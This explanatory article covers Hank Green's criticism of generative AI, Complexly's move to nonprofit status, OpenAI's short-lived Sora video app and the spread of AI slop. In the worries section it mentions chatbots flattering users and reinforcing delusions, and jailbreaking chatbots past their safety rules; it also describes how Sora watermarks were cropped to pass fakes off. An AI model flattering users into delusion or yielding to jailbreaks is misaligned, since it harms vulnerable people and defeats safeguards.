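# Hank Green on generative AI, online creators and synthetic video

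## Who is Hank Green, and what worries him about AI?

Hank Green, born in 1980, is an American science communicator, YouTuber and novelist. In January 2007 he and his brother John, also a novelist, started the video blog Vlogbrothers as a one-year project in which they would talk to each other through public videos instead of in writing. They continued after the year ended, and Vlogbrothers now has about four million subscribers and more than a billion views. In 2010 the brothers founded VidCon, which grew into the largest conference about online video. In January 2012 they launched two educational channels with early funding from YouTube. SciShow explains science, and Crash Course teaches courses that mostly follow the American high-school curriculum. Complexly, the company that makes the educational shows, reports an audience of 32 million on YouTube. Green also has more than eight million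 followers on TikTok.

Work like this depends on trust more than most entertainment does, because few viewers can check what a science presenter tells them, so they rely on his record and their sense of him as a person. Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy* (2026) attributes the brothers' reputation to their being very open and very human, so whatever they publish represents them personally. Lapses can therefore do that reputation serious harm. One of Green's channels caused controversy in 2025 with its presentation of knitting, and in August 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, he told followers he was "mortified" after a dispute over his use of ChatGPT to research a video.

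### How Complexly pays its way

The brothers owned all of Complexly until early 2026, when they gave up their shares and turned it into a nonprofit. Tubefilter's *Hank and John Green are cultivating trust by turning their production company* (2026) reported the change on 4 February. Donations to the company are now tax-deductible in the United States. Hank Green sits on the volunteer board that oversees it and still hosts some shows. John is founder emeritus. The chief executive, Julie Walsh Smith, runs a staff of roughly 80.

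About a tenth of Complexly's revenue is its share of advertising on YouTube, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). The company estimates that another tenth comes from Patreon, a site for paying creators directly, where its fans usually give $5 or $10 a month. Philanthropic funding came to $4.8 million in 2025. The nonprofit's leading first supporters are YouTube, the public broadcaster PBS and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Fans also buy silver "Crash Course" coins that can cost thousands of dollars. Most of the big coin buyers had said they wanted to give more, Green told the AP, but some may have felt odd about donating to a business. Complexly has received project grants since becoming a nonprofit. Carnegie Corporation's *Complexly* (2026) records one from June for a SciShow series on nuclear risk and nuclear misinformation.

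Green's main argument for the change was about incentives. In The Verge's *Hank Green will gladly take billionaire money for education videos* (2026), an interview for the podcast Decoder, he estimated that almost every American school district uses the company's lessons. He said a normal owner would put some of them behind a subscription or sell the company to an educational technology firm. Once schools depended on the lessons, the owner could spend less on making them. The brothers kept rejecting such plans, but Green did not think their personal decisions were a sufficient long-term safeguard. He wanted a company that answers to its audience and to donors who care about that audience.

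Advertising alone could not fund the work. Green said one person with a camera can make a living from a popular channel, but scripted lessons that are always accurate need a staff, and a classroom video cannot stop halfway for a sponsor. He told an interviewer for YouTube's blog that the conversion was a "one-way door" because nobody can take back a donated company the way a creator can withdraw a failed app.

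AI was part of the background to all this but probably not the cause, since Smith told the AP that Complexly had been considering nonprofit status for several years. Still, Green's pitch to donors was about knowing what to believe. "It's never been harder to know what to trust," he said in the announcement that Tubefilter quoted, and he expects trust to become something people will pay for. He cites newspapers as a precedent. Cheap papers once competed for attention with murders and sensational headlines, and by 1980 *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* had editorial standards that set them apart. That history suggests that a trusted outlet can support itself, but it is less reassuring about everyone else, since many readers stayed with the sensational papers.

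### Five terms

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video from a written request. In Crash Course's *Make an AI sound like a YouTuber (LAB)*, Complexly taught viewers to build a small example by training a program on Vlogbrothers transcripts. Given one word, the program completes a sentence in the style of John Green. A chatbot is a program that answers in conversation, using a model trained on large amounts of text. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known.

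Synthetic video is video that comes wholly or largely from generative AI rather than a camera. The Daily Dot's *Pure fad, pure novelty* describes one example, from a feed of clips made with OpenAI's video generator, Sora, in which an old woman argues with police about feeding her pet bear. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they didn't, such as a clip in the same feed of Martin Luther King Jr. talking in Gen Z slang. AI slop is low-effort material that people make with generative AI, usually in bulk, to collect views. *Decoder with Nilay Patel*, a summary of a Green interview, describes a fake doorbell-camera clip in which a baby saves a cat. These categories overlap, and the King clip belongs in at least three of them.

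### Before 2025

Green's views on these tools when they first reached the public are hard to reconstruct. Popular image generators and ChatGPT both arrived in 2022, but his best-documented criticism starts in 2025. He appeared on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork in May 2024, in the episode *A.I. at Your Jobs + Hank Green Talks TikTok*, but the hosts announced him for a segment on how creators were reacting to a possible TikTok ban. The other two segments covered AI at work and a deepfake at a Maryland high school. The Crash Course lesson is older still (it links to GPT-2, an OpenAI text model from 2019), but it is teaching material and isn't evidence of his opinions.

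Without a dated remark from those years, nobody should credit him with early warnings or early enthusiasm, or assume he was indifferent. He has admitted misjudging the internet itself, telling On the Media's *How Hank Green Makes the Truth Go Viral* that in the early days he did not know "how easily it could be used for evil".

### The catalogue in "This is Going to be Very Messy"

Green's widest survey of the subject is a long video, "This is Going to be Very Messy". One viewer, recommending it on Rec League's *This is Going to be Very Messy*, liked that he was "not just complaining about AI" and covered its various problems in depth. An unsigned, undated summary, *Hank Green on AI's Real Danger, Who Controls How We See Reality*, groups the concerns by whether they apply now, soon or later. It paraphrases throughout, so some of the emphasis may be the summariser's rather than Green's. The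 models it mentions suggest the video dates from 2025 or after.

Green says the harms AI already causes include slop, biased algorithms and jailbreaking, which means talking a chatbot out of its safety rules. They also include flattery, which he says nobody predicted. Developers trained chatbots to be helpful, and the chatbots also learned to indulge delusions. People write to Green announcing major scientific discoveries, and he thinks some of them are in psychotic states that a chatbot has reinforced. He sees this as a small, real case of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what its makers intended.

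This mechanism is plausible, but Green's inbox is poor evidence of how often it happens. Well-known science presenters were surely hearing from people with revolutionary theories long before ChatGPT, and letters alone cannot show whether a chatbot started a delusion or only contributed to it later. Still, Green's worry has lasted. According to the *Decoder with Nilay Patel* summary, "AI psychosis" troubles him more than having to compete with easily produced viral clips.

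He also worries about the taking of other people's work to train models. His own complaint is with YouTube, which he criticised for training AI on creators' videos without openly saying so. He told The Verge that YouTube could point to its licence, which every uploader had accepted because they had no choice. The company had often responded to his earlier criticism, but this time there was "basically radio silence".

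Green distrusts what both power companies and AI companies say about AI's energy use. Power companies have a reason to exaggerate the demand, since it helps them get towns to fund new infrastructure, and AI companies have a reason to play it down. Green is concerned about the electricity bills of people who are already short of money. This concern is narrower than the usual one about AI's environmental footprint, and easier to check.

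In the near term, Green worries about an economic bubble, credentials that prove less than they used to, and model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when developers train new models on the output of old ones. His bigger fear is that people will lose a shared set of facts. He says he has taken synthetic videos for real and never found out. He can only be inferring this, but the inference is fair, since anyone who has caught a few fakes late has presumably missed others. He adds that political campaigns are already adjusting how their candidates come across in AI search results. The video also describes a slower loss, in which social media reduces deep reading and AI reduces deep writing, the two habits that train people to reason about difficult things.

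Green's longer-term worries include autonomous warfare, weakened thinking skills, mass unemployment and superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. He argues most fully about lost apprenticeships. People become good at a job by first being bad at it, while making ugly logos, writing simple database queries or doing basic legal research. If AI takes that work, employers stop hiring beginners, and five to ten years later there are too few senior people. This assumes that AI still won't be able to do the senior work by then. If it can, there will be no shortage, and the problem will instead be the unemployment he also worries about.

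Green has many worries about AI, but he is not against the technology as such. Plagiarism Today notes that he has stopped short of calling it worthless. He has also discussed AI and mathematical proofs with Grant Sanderson, of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, in a conversation linked in the show notes to *Episode 83* of the podcast Normal Men.

### Why he puts control over reality first

Green worries most that a few companies will define reality for everyone else. According to the summary, he reasons roughly as follows. People get more and more of what they know through chatbots and recommendation feeds, the videos that a platform's software picks for each viewer. Together, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta control most of these channels. AI has a narrowing effect because so many people put their questions to so few systems, whereas social media fragmented the public. An owner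 can also influence the answers. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, openly says that its chatbot Grok will influence people to "have more babies".

Green's worry depends only on people handing over their choices, which he thinks they have already done. It doesn't require a scientific breakthrough or a machine with plans of its own. He told The Verge that viewers still click on something on YouTube, but that in short-video feeds such as TikTok's people no longer choose at all, and prefer it that way. In *Hank Green*, the notes to her podcast interview with him, Sharma describes his concern as one about incentives, not bad engineering: the technology sorts people into silos because it is so good at keeping them watching.

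There is strong evidence for the handover, which anyone can see on a bus, but the evidence that owners can then steer what people believe is weaker. Musk's remark shows a worrying intention, but not an effect. Green's own position is a little awkward because Google, one of the five companies, owns YouTube, which is among Complexly's leading supporters. He is open about this and called himself "the most biased person you can talk to about YouTube".

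The second half of the video raises a different challenge to Green's fears. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, expects the profitable models of the future to be small, specialised ones that run on phones. Newcomers could then compete more easily, and the giants would lose their advantage. Newport also claims that making models bigger had stopped bringing proportional gains. According to the summary, companies then turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, to get more capability without relying only on scale, so his claim does not mean that progress had stopped. He could still be right about small models, in which case part of what Green fears would be temporary. The feeds would remain, because their hold depends on audience size rather than model size.

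Ranking all this above superintelligence makes more sense as a judgment about timing and likelihood, because people are already quietly losing agency. The ranking is hard to defend on severity alone, since even a small chance of human extinction, if the chance is real, outweighs a great deal of manipulation.

Green does not dismiss the larger danger either. fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) attacks him for taking it too seriously. He had done a friendly hour-long interview with Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill humanity. He then presented a SciShow video, "We've Lost Control of AI", which the campaign group Control AI paid for and which sent viewers to the group's website. In it he read out the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning from 2023, but left out the word "extinction".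 The essay's points about the funding and the missing word are fair, but it wrongly says that Nobel laureates had not signed the statement. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who both won Nobel Prizes in 2024, signed it.

The essay's main objection is that talk of extinction would worsen Green's own first concern by helping to put AI in fewer hands. It argues that Control AI wants governments to license AI development, and that licences would eliminate the free, open models that compete with the big companies. That would depend on how a law treated open models, and the essayist assumes that promised exemptions would never come. But the conflict is real for Green, who worries about both dangers, because a licensing law written to prevent superintelligence could easily leave the same five companies in charge.

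## What did Green object to in the Sora app, and do his objections hold?

Green made his angriest case against OpenAI, one of those five companies, in October 2025, within ten days of it launching a social network for synthetic video. He called his video "Give me a single reason why Sora2 should exist". He shouts through much of it, sometimes directly at Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but he also makes five arguments, some better than others.

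### What the app did

OpenAI released the Sora app on 30 September 2025 for iPhones in the United States and Canada, by invitation only. Users typed a request and got a clip of about ten seconds, with sound, a few minutes later. The model behind it, Sora 2, followed the laws of physics better than earlier ones. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) gave the example of a missed basketball shot. Older models might make the ball jump into the hoop, but in Sora 2 it bounced off the backboard. Users could post their clips to a feed that scrolled like TikTok's, and remix each other's videos.

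The app's main attraction was a feature that OpenAI first called cameos and later characters. Users recorded one video with sound so the app could verify their identity and copy their face and voice. They chose who could put them in videos. They could also see every clip they appeared in, including other people's drafts, and delete clips or withdraw permission. Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora* noted with some surprise that Altman let anyone use his likeness.

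In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI also promised to block depictions of public figures who had not opted in. At launch, it put a visible watermark on every video, along with C2PA metadata, an industry-standard signature in the file that records where the video came from.

### Is the feed worth anyone's time?

Green had scrolled through "SlopTok", his name for feeds of Sora-made videos, and called it "pure fad, pure novelty". He argued that the internet already has plenty of good video, so anyone who enjoys SlopTok should rethink how they use media. His argument assumes that the clips offer little beyond surprise, and that surprise wears off.

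Many people enjoyed Sora at first, and the app passed a million downloads in less than five days. M.G. Siegler, who writes Spyglass, found many of the clips "really, truly funny", though he said the joke might get old fast. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* corrects an initial judgment that favored Vibes, the AI video feed Meta had launched a week before Sora. Part of the appeal was seeing friends in the clips, since watching someone you know fight a Mortal Kombat character is funnier than watching a stranger do it.

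OpenAI had anticipated the objection. Altman wrote in *Sora 2* that it was easy to imagine everyone "being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed". (RL is reinforcement learning, here used to learn what keeps people watching.) The company responded with a feed that favoured people the user followed and took instructions in plain language. The app also asked users from time to time about their wellbeing and limited how long teenagers could scroll. The company said it was not optimising for time spent, but the ranking signals listed in OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) include views, likes and comments, much as on other recommendation feeds. The feed was supposed to differ in what OpenAI used these signals for, which users had no way to check.

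Later usage figures show that Green was right that the app was a novelty for many of its users. It peaked at about a million users, then quickly fell to around 500,000 and never recovered, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. By January 2026 it had dropped out of the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026). The app could still be worthwhile for others. Days after the launch, Altman reported in his blog post *Sora update #1* that people were making far more videos than expected, many for very small audiences. Green's complaint about SlopTok hardly applies to someone who makes a silly clip for three friends.

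A more serious defence is that cheap video opens film-making to people who have ideas but no camera, crew or money. Altman wrote of "how open the playing field suddenly feels" and predicted an explosion of creativity. *'Give Me a Single Reason Why Sora 2 Should Exist'*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, took up Green's challenge and granted that the technology might lower barriers, but doubted that AI companies cared much about that. Film-makers can still make good use of the technology, whatever the companies' motives. A better answer for Green is that this defence justifies a video generator but does little to justify an endless feed of ten-second clips. OpenAI could have offered the generator without the feed, since it already had a video generator on the web before it launched the app.

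### Does advertising contradict OpenAI's promise?

Green had noticed that ChatGPT was starting to produce feeds for people to scroll without being asked, and he took this as preparation for advertisements. "If the business model of OpenAI is advertising, then it's nothing," he said in the clip that The Daily Dot quoted. The business was supposed to be that "40% of people lose their jobs" and OpenAI does the work far more cheaply. He was inferring beliefs from behaviour. A company that expected to sell labour on that scale would hardly bother with TikTok's advertising money, so if OpenAI did bother, perhaps it no longer believed its own forecasts. Cal Newport raised a similar suspicion in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*

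When critics made this point on X, Altman replied that almost all of OpenAI's research effort still went into AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He wrote that the company needed capital for that, and that it was nice to make people smile and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need". At launch, OpenAI's only stated plan to make money from Sora was to charge for extra videos when demand was high.

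A company can, without contradiction, show advertisements to its free users and sell labour to businesses. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* attributes most of Sora's revenue, however, to subscribers on OpenAI's $20 and $200 monthly plans, and puts Sora's losses at roughly $1 million a day. OpenAI did begin testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, so Green was right on that point.

But Green concluded too much from it. When OpenAI ran short of computing power that spring, it gave up the video app and kept its coding tools, business products and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Altman wanted the capacity for "automated researchers and companies", he said in an interview reported in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. That is very close to the business Green thought OpenAI was abandoning. His argument works better as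 a narrower claim that Sora was an expensive distraction from the company's stated purpose.

### The "lawsuit magnet"

Green also said that OpenAI had "launched a lawsuit magnet into the world" by letting people make deepfakes of celebrities and historical figures. He thought the company should bear some responsibility for the results even though users write the requests. That seems fair, since OpenAI's model produces every frame from a user's sentence or two.

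The app's legal risks involved copyright and likeness. OpenAI at first required copyright owners to ask for removal, which Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) called a hands-off approach. Users made clips with characters from *Dragon Ball Z*, *Rick and Morty* and *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios told their clients to opt out, and legal experts expected lawsuits if OpenAI kept the policy.

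OpenAI's likely defence was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025) points out that the company would need this defence both for training Sora on copyrighted works and for the videos Sora produced. Courts consider, among other things, whether the new work displaces the original in the market, so OpenAI could win on training and still lose over a generated clip of SpongeBob.

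Within days of the launch, Altman announced that rights holders would get finer control over their characters, close to an opt-in system, and a share of revenue. In December 2025 Disney, an obvious potential plaintiff, agreed to a $1 billion deal that would bring more than 200 of its characters to Sora. YouTube is a precedent for a service surviving copyright lawsuits. According to Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?*, early YouTube was full of infringing material until a lawsuit pushed it to check every upload against a database.

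Requiring permission to use a living person's likeness was a good rule. *Sora and The Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*, which is otherwise deeply sceptical of the feed, calls the requirement highly reasonable for public figures. The rule did not protect the dead. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., some with racist language, and his daughter Bernice King said the videos used his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way (Gutierrez, 2025). OpenAI and the King estate announced on 16 October 2025 (*Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, 2025) that the company was pausing depictions of him. OpenAI acted only after the estate asked, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*.

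OpenAI cited "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but accepted that families should have the final say and invited other estates to opt out, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025). The free speech point deserves some weight, since nobody should need a family's permission to satirise a dead politician. But the policy left grieving relatives to find the videos before they could object. Green had complained about this kind of clip, and he was right about the problem, even though a public complaint rather than a lawsuit changed the policy in King's case.

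### Friction and the pet bear

Tubefilter's *MrBeast is anxious about Sora taking his watch time* (2025) quotes Green shouting, "The friction matters, Sam!" Friction is the effort, cost or skill that a task requires, which limits how many people do it. A convincing fake video used to take editing skill and a lot of time, so usually only a few determined people made one. Once a fake takes only a typed sentence, the much larger group of people with a passing urge to fool others can make them too. Green's claim is about how many people make fakes and who they are, so it would hold even if the best fakes were no better than before.

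Green's example is the clip of the old woman and her pet bear, which looks like police body camera footage. He said credible peers of his had believed it.

That could easily happen. Someone types the request, and Sora 2 returns the clip with voices. The app adds a small "Sora" watermark when the maker downloads it. The maker, or anyone who reposts the clip, crops or covers the mark and uploads the result to TikTok or Instagram. Viewers there see what looks like police footage. They expect it to be rough, so a blur or a strange camera angle raises no suspicion. The metadata may survive the editing and the upload, but hardly anyone inspects a file while scrolling. OpenAI can trace a video back to Sora with internal tools that viewers don't have. The story is also too trivial for most people to look up.

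Green made the cropping sound easier than it was. He described a tiny mark at the top or bottom of the picture, but Pixel Envy observed that it moved around the margins every few seconds, which made it harder to crop out, though not impossible. The mark also read only "Sora", with nothing about AI, so only people who knew what Sora was would recognise it as a warning. Altman conceded in a question-and-answer session that people were "already finding ways to remove it", according to Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming?* Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, said his team was working on a clearer watermark. In a December 2025 statement to WBUR (2025), OpenAI still cited its watermarks, its metadata and its ban on deceptive use. OpenAI had said at launch that all videos carried visible watermarks, but its later *Creating with Sora safely* claimed them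 for "many".

Green never claimed that Sora invented fakes, so the usual reply that they already existed is true but doesn't answer him. A former OpenAI engineer gave a better reply in Michigan Public's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal'* (2025), an NPR report: "If OpenAI didn't release Sora, someone else would have." Meta's Vibes and Google's video generator, Veo 3, were already out. If a similar app was only weeks away, holding Sora back would have gained very little time. Still, the same report found that personalised AI slop took off only with the Sora app. The quoted phrase in its title is how Daisy Soderberg-Rivkin, a former trust and safety manager at TikTok, described what the app had done for deepfakes.

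Friction stops malicious people, but it also stops harmless ones, including the young film-makers Altman had in mind. Yet OpenAI itself relied on friction when it required a recording to verify identity, handed out invitation codes and blocked some requests. By 10 October users were finding celebrity videos harder to make. Green and Altman therefore agree that friction works, but disagree about how much of it to keep and where.

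OpenAI later removed some of Sora's consent protection for private individuals. Users could upload photos of family and friends and turn them into video after attesting that those people consented. The company applied stricter filters to these videos and said they would always carry watermarks. Even so, a user's word that someone else has consented is much weaker protection than a recording that only that person can make.

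Green's evidence is thin, since one clip and some unnamed peers cannot show how many more people now make fakes. But the mechanism he describes is convincing, which makes this the best of his five arguments, and people who have run safety teams describe it in similar terms. Aaron Rodericks, head of trust and safety at the social network Bluesky, told NPR that people could now turn a rumour about an immigrant or a politician into believable video proof with no effort. Soderberg-Rivkin worried less about a single fake swinging an election than about a general loss of trust. When fakes are everywhere, a powerful person can also dismiss real footage as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. This kind of damage depends more on the number of fakes than on the success of any one of them, so it matters a great deal how easy they are to make.

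### Who should be in charge?

Green also criticized the people behind the app. OpenAI's leaders have said that their technology could be catastrophic. Green argued that anyone in charge of something that "by their own admission, destroys humanity" needs a strong sense of responsibility. In his view, people willing to create SlopTok have shown that they lack it.

Altman's general defence of early releases is that "society and technology have to co-evolve". He said in a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building* that a company can't drop a finished technology on the world at the end. The Sora team applied this to video, describing the launch in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* as a way to establish norms before more powerful models arrive. The argument has some merit, since people who have seen a hundred fake bodycam clips may be harder to fool with the next one. But it supports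 showing people what the model can do more than it supports building a social network around it.

A frivolous app like Sora is weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle a truly dangerous model. The company could reasonably say that it would test such a model much harder before release. Green's argument also leaves open who should be in charge instead, which is an awkward gap because he worries so much about concentrated power.

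Green's case would have been stronger if he had examined how OpenAI corrected its mistakes. With copyright and the King videos, OpenAI released the app first and changed the rules after people complained. Altman was open about this, promising "some good decisions and some missteps" and quick corrections. That approach is tolerable for copyrighted characters like SpongeBob, but bad for a technology whose first serious failure might be impossible to repair. Commercial pressure also makes the habit hard to break. One former OpenAI employee told NPR that in the race for AI video, companies would "bend the rules to stay competitive".

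### Why OpenAI closed the app

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would shut down Sora. The app closed on 26 April, and the company set 24 September as the end date for the API, which let other developers build on the model, according to Particle's *OpenAI's Sora Shutdown Unravels Disney Deal as Company Refocuses on AI Agents*. The Disney partnership also ended, though the two companies kept discussing other ways to work together.

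OpenAI shut Sora down mainly to free up computing power. "It's always about compute," Altman said. OpenAI told Engadget that the research team would keep working on simulations of the physical world to help develop robots (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Tangermann in *Slopped Out*, executives wanted the chips for coding and business products, and neither Sora's huge bills nor its copyright liabilities drove the decision. The Decoder, drawing on the same newspaper, adds that competition from Anthropic was decisive and that some people inside OpenAI feared the low-quality clips would damage its brand.

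That last worry is close to Green's, but it was secondary, so the closure does little to vindicate him. OpenAI did not say that deepfakes, lost trust or wasted hours had changed its mind. At the launch, Altman had promised to discontinue Sora if most users did not feel better off after six months and the company could not fix that. The app lasted just under seven months, but he gave no sign of having applied that test.

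Altman made one admission that helps Green's case against feeds. Before the shortage, OpenAI had considered putting Sora into ChatGPT, but it realised that the incentives would lead to "decisions to win that we just didn't want to make", Altman said in iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026). In July 2026 he also said that he got hooked on TikTok while studying it for Sora, and deleted it after a three-hour session. The headline of The Next Web's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026) claims that OpenAI killed Sora for the same reason, but the article itself attributes the decision to computing costs and competition.

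Synthetic video has carried on without the app. Investors reportedly put $3 billion into the field in 2025 (Tech Brew, *OpenAI shuts down Sora app*). According to Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026), Seedance, Veo and Kling had overtaken OpenAI's model before the shutdown. Their owners, ByteDance, Google and Kuaishou, each have a large video platform that constantly supplies new footage for training. Most people had been watching AI clips on TikTok and Instagram rather than in the Sora app. Copies of Sora videos posted there remained after the app closed, and critics quoted in Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026) complained that people harmed by them still had no redress.

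## What does Green expect AI slop to do to creators and audiences?

AI slop kept spreading after the Sora app closed, but Green doubts that people will keep wanting it. In February 2026, Nilay Patel, who hosts Decoder for The Verge, asked him how Complexly would compete with the slop on the big platforms. "I find myself not that worried about it," Green said, though four months earlier he had been shouting at Sam Altman. He still worried about what fakes do to people who believe them, but he was optimistic about what people value and whom they will reward for making it.

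### Why cheap videos should lose their appeal

Green thinks AI content is slop when it takes little effort to make, as when someone types a prompt and posts the result. He wouldn't use the word for a good website built with Lovable, a program that writes code from a description, because a person still had to decide how the site should work and what its visitors would want.

He also thinks people quickly learn to spot work that takes little effort. Pictures from OpenAI's image generator were once yellowish, with the same font and similar-looking characters, and Green says anyone who had seen three could recognise the next. When something is that easy to make, everyone makes it, and "we will immediately rebel against it because that's how art works". It becomes a commodity that people may still use but no longer love. Good ideas and an understanding of other people stay scarce, so viewers look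 for work that took human attention and for makers who can credibly promise quality. Green guessed that between one and five legacy media institutions would survive this transition, with newer organisations replacing the rest.

He offered all this tentatively, as something that might hold for a while but perhaps not for a century. Rebellion depends on people recognizing AI video, and Green conceded that on short-video feeds they may not know they are watching it "most of the time". He was more confident about long videos in which an AI voice reads an AI script over slowly zooming photos, saying you'd have to be "a little brain rotted" to watch two. Yet 404 Media's *AI Slop Is Drowning Out Human YouTubers* describes how "Boring History" videos of roughly this kind make it harder to find work that people spent months researching. Many people play such videos to fall asleep and are unlikely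 to rebel against them.

Slop can also stay profitable after most people have tired of it. In a discussion published by Brookings (2026), a speaker described YouTubers who teach others to make AI videos for small children. Their advice was to "make them at scale and something will trend". If each clip costs almost nothing, one hit can pay for many failures. Green partly agrees, since he expects people to keep watching slop occasionally, as they watch dash-cam footage of car crashes. His forecast is therefore more about what people will value than about how much slop there will be.

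### Who does the choosing?

Patel asked how people could choose to give up slop if, as Green believes, they have handed their choices to recommendation feeds. Patel said he had no way to tell TikTok or Instagram to stop showing it to him. He called the competition for his time "a zero-sum game", since every minute he spent watching a cat dance was a minute he wasn't watching Green. Green replied that slop would become one kind of content, and not the kind people want. His reply answers the worry about taste but doesn't address the time slop takes away from his videos.

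Viewers have some influence, because swiping past a video affects what comes next. Green told Sharma that someone might watch 500 TikToks in an hour but only five YouTube videos, which gives TikTok far more data about preferences. The feed could adjust quickly if slop bored people, but it responds to what holds their attention, and plenty of people watch a silly clip to the end and then wish they hadn't. Platforms have begun to introduce more direct controls. The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that Pinterest lets users choose how much AI content they see and that TikTok was testing ways to reduce it. These controls work only if the platform can tell which videos are AI-generated.

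Green described another possibility to Sharma while talking about rage bait. If viewers who dislike rage bait leave TikTok, the remaining audience is more receptive to it, so creators have to make more of it to get views, and more people leave. The same could happen with slop. Green predicts that discerning viewers will rebel against it, but if they do so by leaving, the platform could end up worse than before.

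### What creators earn

YouTube gives creators 55% of the advertising revenue from their ordinary videos and a smaller share from Shorts, its short vertical videos. Green considers this a better deal than most platforms offer. He compared Instagram's payments to a slot machine whose rules change every two weeks until "one day the money will just stop".

But the creator's percentage is the same no matter how much a video cost to make. If a video brings in $1,000 of advertising, its creator gets $550. Nearly all of that is profit for someone who typed a prompt, but it may not cover a day's work at a company that pays writers, animators and fact-checkers. A slop channel can therefore do well with an audience too small to support Complexly.

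Creators were easy to replace even before generative AI. Patel spoke of competing with an "army of teenagers who will work for free on Instagram". Green said newcomers to TikTok are thrilled to be heard, and that this is enough for about six months, until they need to pay rent. Some then start a podcast or find other things to sell, while others burn out, and anybody can take their place. He said platforms have realised they can burn through people. This may help explain his calm about slop, which is entering a market where many people already worked for nothing. Still, someone with a video generator can make far more clips in a day than a teenager can film.

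Creators also supply footage for training AI. Green objected to YouTube's licence partly on competitive grounds, because it let the company describe its training data as consensual, unlike that of rivals who took material without asking. He suspects that YouTube ignored him because the big companies are racing to build a "digital god". The 55% share covers advertising, so it pays creators nothing for helping to improve a Google video generator whose clips may compete with theirs.

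Green's remedy is patronage. He told other educational creators that "somebody should be giving you money", preferably the early employees of OpenAI and Meta who have more than they can use, and suggested that some creators become charities as Complexly did. This is sensible advice, but it seems at odds with his forecast that audiences will reward careful human work, which suggests such work shouldn't need rich donors. Presumably it needs them because free, accurate lessons cost more to make than advertising brings in, with or without slop. Even if audiences prefer human work, as Green expects, its makers could still go broke.

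### The yellow press

Green's model for recovery is the American yellow press of the 1890s. He told Sharma that printing and paper had become cheap and publishers had learned to sell advertisements against large readerships, so they could almost give their papers away. William Randolph Hearst and Joseph Pulitzer competed to grab the most attention. Many of their readers were the first generation in their families who could read, and had not yet decided whether to trust newspapers. Third Bit's *Big Tech is Like the Penny Press* (2026) describes the contest as an escalation in which each paper had to match the other's excesses, although neither publisher set out to damage democracy.

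In Green's telling, newspapers improved because "people changed," without publishers ever deciding to behave better. Readers began to recognise and resent manipulation, headline writers ran out of new tricks, and newsrooms had to compete on credibility. By the 1980s, getting a big story wrong could be a financial crisis for a paper.

This gives readers too much of the credit. Pulitzer himself left money for a school of journalism at Columbia University, which opened in 1912, and American newspaper editors adopted a code of ethics in 1923. Later, many cities lost their competing dailies, and a paper with no local rival is freer to show restraint. By Green's own dates, the change also took most of a century, which is too slow to help creators who need income now.

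Green says he doesn't know how it would happen again. "I can't work through how that happens mechanistically, which worries me," he told Sharma, adding that today's problem may be structurally harder. One difficulty is that people scrolling a feed often don't know who made a clip, whereas newspaper readers knew which paper they were buying and could stop. An anonymous channel that loses its reputation can also start again under another name.

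Direct support for a named creator is closer to a newspaper subscription. Green told The Verge that Crash Course's fundraisers grew every year, even while Complexly was still a business. Some people will clearly pay for work they trust, but they were already doing so before synthetic video became widespread, so the donations aren't evidence that anyone is turning away from slop.

### How much slop is there?

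The best-known count comes from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software. For its *AI Slop Report*, Kapwing opened a new YouTube account in October 2025 and classified the first 500 Shorts that appeared. It found that 104 (21%) were AI-generated and classed 165 (33%) as "brainrot", meaning compulsive nonsense that often involves AI but need not. The categories can overlap, so the two figures can't simply be added. Kapwing later tested a new TikTok account and put the share of slop at 59%, about three times YouTube's rate (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*).

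A new account shows what a platform recommends before it has much data on the viewer, so it is a poor guide to whether regular viewers are turning against slop. One account is also a small sample, however many videos it shows, because how the researcher watches affects which videos come next.

The New York Times, which had no software to sell, examined more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. Its reporters watched popular children's channels, then scrolled through Shorts for 15 minutes at a time, checking the videos by eye and with an AI detector. In one session, after a CoComelon song, more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals, though that figure is not an average across sessions.

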